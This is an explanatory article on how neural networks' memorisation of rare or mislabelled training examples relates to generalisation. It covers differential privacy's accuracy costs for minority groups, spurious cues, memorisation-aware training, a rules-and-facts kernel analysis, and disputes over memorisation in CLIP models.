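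A differentially private learner can do well on common kinds of example but must do badly on rare ones, because the privacy guarantee weakens as more training examples support the same prediction. Together, ℓ such examples can multiply the prediction's probability by up to e^(ℓε). At ε = 0.1, one example can raise a probability by at most 11% of its value, while 50 examples could raise it 148-fold if it started low enough.

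The loss of accuracy can fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose that cases of a kind with only one training example make up 5% of new cases in one group of patients and 30% in another, and that an ordinary network gets these cases right. With ten labels and ε = 1, accuracy must fall by at least 3.6 points in the first group and 22 points in the second. If the second group is small, its loss will barely affect average accuracy.

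### When memorising the exceptions does harm

In the example of the cows on grass, memorisation lets the network fit the training data without learning what a cow looks like. Bayat and colleagues isolated this effect with artificial data. Each input has a core feature (corresponding to the animal), a misleading cue (corresponding to the background) and random details unique to that input. The cue matches the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. They also scaled up the cue so that a model would learn it first.

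Without the random details, the model used the cue to fit the majority. It could then reduce its loss on the exceptions only by learning the core feature, and it became accurate on both groups. When the researchers added the random details, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, but it failed on new examples where the cue was wrong. Bayat and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a linear model in this situation approaches perfect training accuracy while its predictions on new examples follow the cue alone, which makes them no better than guessing on the paper's test data.

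Memorisation-aware training uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example in question. Two networks each train on a different half of the data and predict the labels of the other half. The main network's loss includes these held-out predictions, so the network has little left to learn from an example whose label can be predicted from the others. If the held-out prediction gives the right label a probability of only 10%, the main network has to compensate, which pushes it towards features that the first two networks missed.

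The table compares this method with ordinary training on two image and two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, memorisation-aware | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
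| CelebA (faces) | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

On three of the datasets, the method lowered average accuracy by 3 to 7 points but raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 7 to 43 points. Estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds also fell, especially for birds on unusual backgrounds.

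The lower memorisation scores may be a result of learning better features rather than the cause of the improvement. Another method in the comparison, which gives more weight to poorly predicted examples, reached 90.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, with a higher average of 94.2%. So the experiments are good evidence that networks can avoid this failure, but weaker evidence that they avoid it by memorising less.

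Bayat and colleagues also showed that memorising noise can be harmless if a model can fit the noise separately from the underlying pattern. They fitted models to a smooth curve with noisy target values. When each input carried faint random details, the model learned the curve and fitted the noise with narrow spikes at the training points. When the details were ten times as strong, the model relied on them too much and learned only part of the curve. Without these details, it could fit the noise only by distorting the curve, and it predicted new points poorly.

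### A larger gap with less memorisation

Misleading patterns can also produce a large generalisation gap without much memorisation of individual examples. *Anatomy of a failure* compared networks that detect tumours in images of prostate tissue. The researchers imaged the same tissue sections in ten infrared bands and, after staining them, in ordinary colour. They trained the same type of network on each kind of image and tested it on patients outside the training set.

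The infrared images contain more chemical information than the stained images, but the networks trained on them did worse. Their average accuracy was 87.6% in training and 76.4% on new patients, a gap of 11.2 points. For the stained images, the figures were 90.1% and 83.9%, a gap of 6.2 points. The infrared networks had learned little about the shape of the tissue. Retraining them on images that were each blurred until only the average spectrum remained lowered their test accuracy by less than half a point.

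Networks trained on stained images had memorised an estimated 4.9 points more than those trained on infrared images. The estimate comes from removing the hardest 5% of training images, which left the test accuracy of the stained-image networks fairly stable but raised that of the infrared networks by 2.36%. The paper concludes that the infrared networks relied more on misleading patterns shared by many images, which do more harm than memorising isolated images.

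The data include several images from each patient, which could partly explain why the gap and memorisation lead to different conclusions. Images from one patient resemble one another, so a network that has learned some peculiarity of the patient's tissue from some of the images can label another correctly without training on it. That image then has a low memorisation score, even though the peculiarity doesn't help the network with new patients. The improvement of 2.36% is also small compared with the uncertainty in the infrared networks' test accuracy, which is about five points either way across different divisions of the patients.

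### Rules and facts in one network

Some tasks require a model to memorise exceptions as well as learn a rule. For example, a language model must learn to form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "jumped", but also memorise that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one model can do both.

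Their inputs are random vectors with two possible labels. A rule sets the label for most of the training examples. The remaining examples, a fraction ε of the total, are the facts, and their labels are random. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The learner isn't told which examples are facts. The researchers measure its error on new examples labelled by the rule and the share of training facts it gets wrong.

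A single-layer network, which adds up weighted inputs, can't do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule. Stronger regularisation helps it learn the rule, up to a point, but reduces the number of facts it memorises.

Richer models can escape the trade-off. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example. In their setting, any standard similarity function behaves like

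$$K(r)=\mu_1^2\,r+\mu_\star^2\,r^2$$

where r is the correlation between two inputs. With 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of around 0.01, so r² is about 0.0001. When an input is compared with itself, r² is 1. The squared term therefore gives each training example its own storage space that hardly affects predictions for other inputs, while the linear term learns the rule.

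The balance between the two terms determines whether the model has to give anything up. With squared loss, the regularisation strength that gives the best accuracy on the rule is

$$\lambda_{\text{opt}}=c\,\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

or zero if that is negative. If 10% of the examples are facts, c is about 0.94. When μ⋆² is exactly 0.94μ₁², the best setting is no regularisation, and the model learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can while recalling every fact. With a smaller squared term, the model needs extra regularisation and forgets some facts. With a larger one, it remembers them all but learns the rule less well. Under another common loss, the hinge loss, the two optima come close but don't coincide.

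Even at the ideal balance, the kernel learns the rule less well than the best possible learner. As the number of examples per dimension, n/d, grows, the kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), while the lowest achievable error falls in proportion to 1/(n/d). Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

They also used CIFAR-10 photographs, giving cats and dogs their true labels and 1,228 cars random ones. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network of the same size without regularisation, then refitted only the last step with different amounts of regularisation. At its best accuracy on new cats and dogs, the two-layer network still forgot some car labels. The four-layer network recalled every car label at its best accuracy, which was higher than the two-layer network's.

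This shows that a trained network can avoid the trade-off, but Farné and colleagues caution that depth may not be the reason. The task may also be easier than it looks, because cars differ so much from cats and dogs that a network can store the cars' labels without disturbing the features it uses for the animals. Randomly labelling some of the cats would be a harder test.

### The dispute over image-text models

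Jayaraman and colleagues' best remedy for memorisation in CLIP was to hide 30% of the caption tokens, which lowered accuracy by about one point. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLIPMem, report that memorisation in CLIP models can fall while accuracy rises. They focused on the captions because they found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder.

Training on COCO with five different captions for each picture instead of one lowered the average CLIPMem score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the model's representations from 63.1% to 64.9%. Adding five generated versions of each picture lowered the score further, to 0.417, with an accuracy of 64.8%. Captions written by a language model worked about as well as human ones. Adding a little random noise to the text representations during training also reduced memorisation and improved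 accuracy.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Extra captions add information, whereas hiding tokens removes it, so the gain in accuracy may come from richer data rather than weaker memorisation. The reductions also differ greatly in size. Wang and colleagues' score fell by about 5%, while hiding tokens cut Jayaraman and colleagues' precision gap by more than 60%. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a small reduction is easier to achieve without losing accuracy.

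The two measures also respond to different kinds of memorisation. CLIPMem registers memorised wrong captions, which the déjà vu test largely misses. A remedy that reduces memorisation of wrong captions can therefore lower CLIPMem and raise accuracy with little effect on the déjà vu test result. The researchers also measured accuracy differently, with Jayaraman and colleagues classifying pictures without training on their labels. Applying both measures and both accuracy tests to the same models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

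Wang and colleagues removed the most memorised image-caption pairs from COCO and retrained the model. Removing up to 100 of these pairs gave better accuracy than removing random ones, but somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, removing memorised pairs began to do more harm. On 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, this reversal came between 1,600 and 3,200. They suggest that the first pairs removed mostly had wrong captions, while later ones were unusual but correct and helped the model with similar pictures.

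### What decides the cost

Because the mean memorisation score is approximately the generalisation gap, it can fall only if held-out accuracy rises or training accuracy falls. If a network still gets 98% of its training photographs right, its mean score can fall from 0.28 to 0.23 only if its held-out accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Better features, more varied captions or more data can raise held-out accuracy in this way. Differential privacy and strong regularisation instead limit how well the network fits its training set, which may also lower held-out accuracy.

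How much accuracy is lost by reducing memorisation depends on how often the rare examples recur and whether anything else predicts their labels. Feldman and Zhang found a real loss on photographs in their removal experiments, but limiting fitting in the same way would lose almost no accuracy if the rare examples were all outliers. With more data, a learner has to store less about each kind of example, though this decreases quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. A larger dataset may also add new rare kinds, so the number of kinds with only one example may not fall.

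Memorising wrong labels is worthless or harmful, but mislabelled examples and unusual, correctly labelled ones can both have high scores. Developers who remove examples by score alone will eventually discard useful ones, as happened with the captioned pictures. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring examples first would avoid much of this loss.

Other measures of memorisation have no fixed relation to accuracy. Raising VICReg's invariance weight sharply reduced its déjà vu score with almost no loss of accuracy, because an encoder can recognise a swan without linking it to a particular patch of water. An image copied from the training data isn't new, so a generator that copies less can produce more new images.
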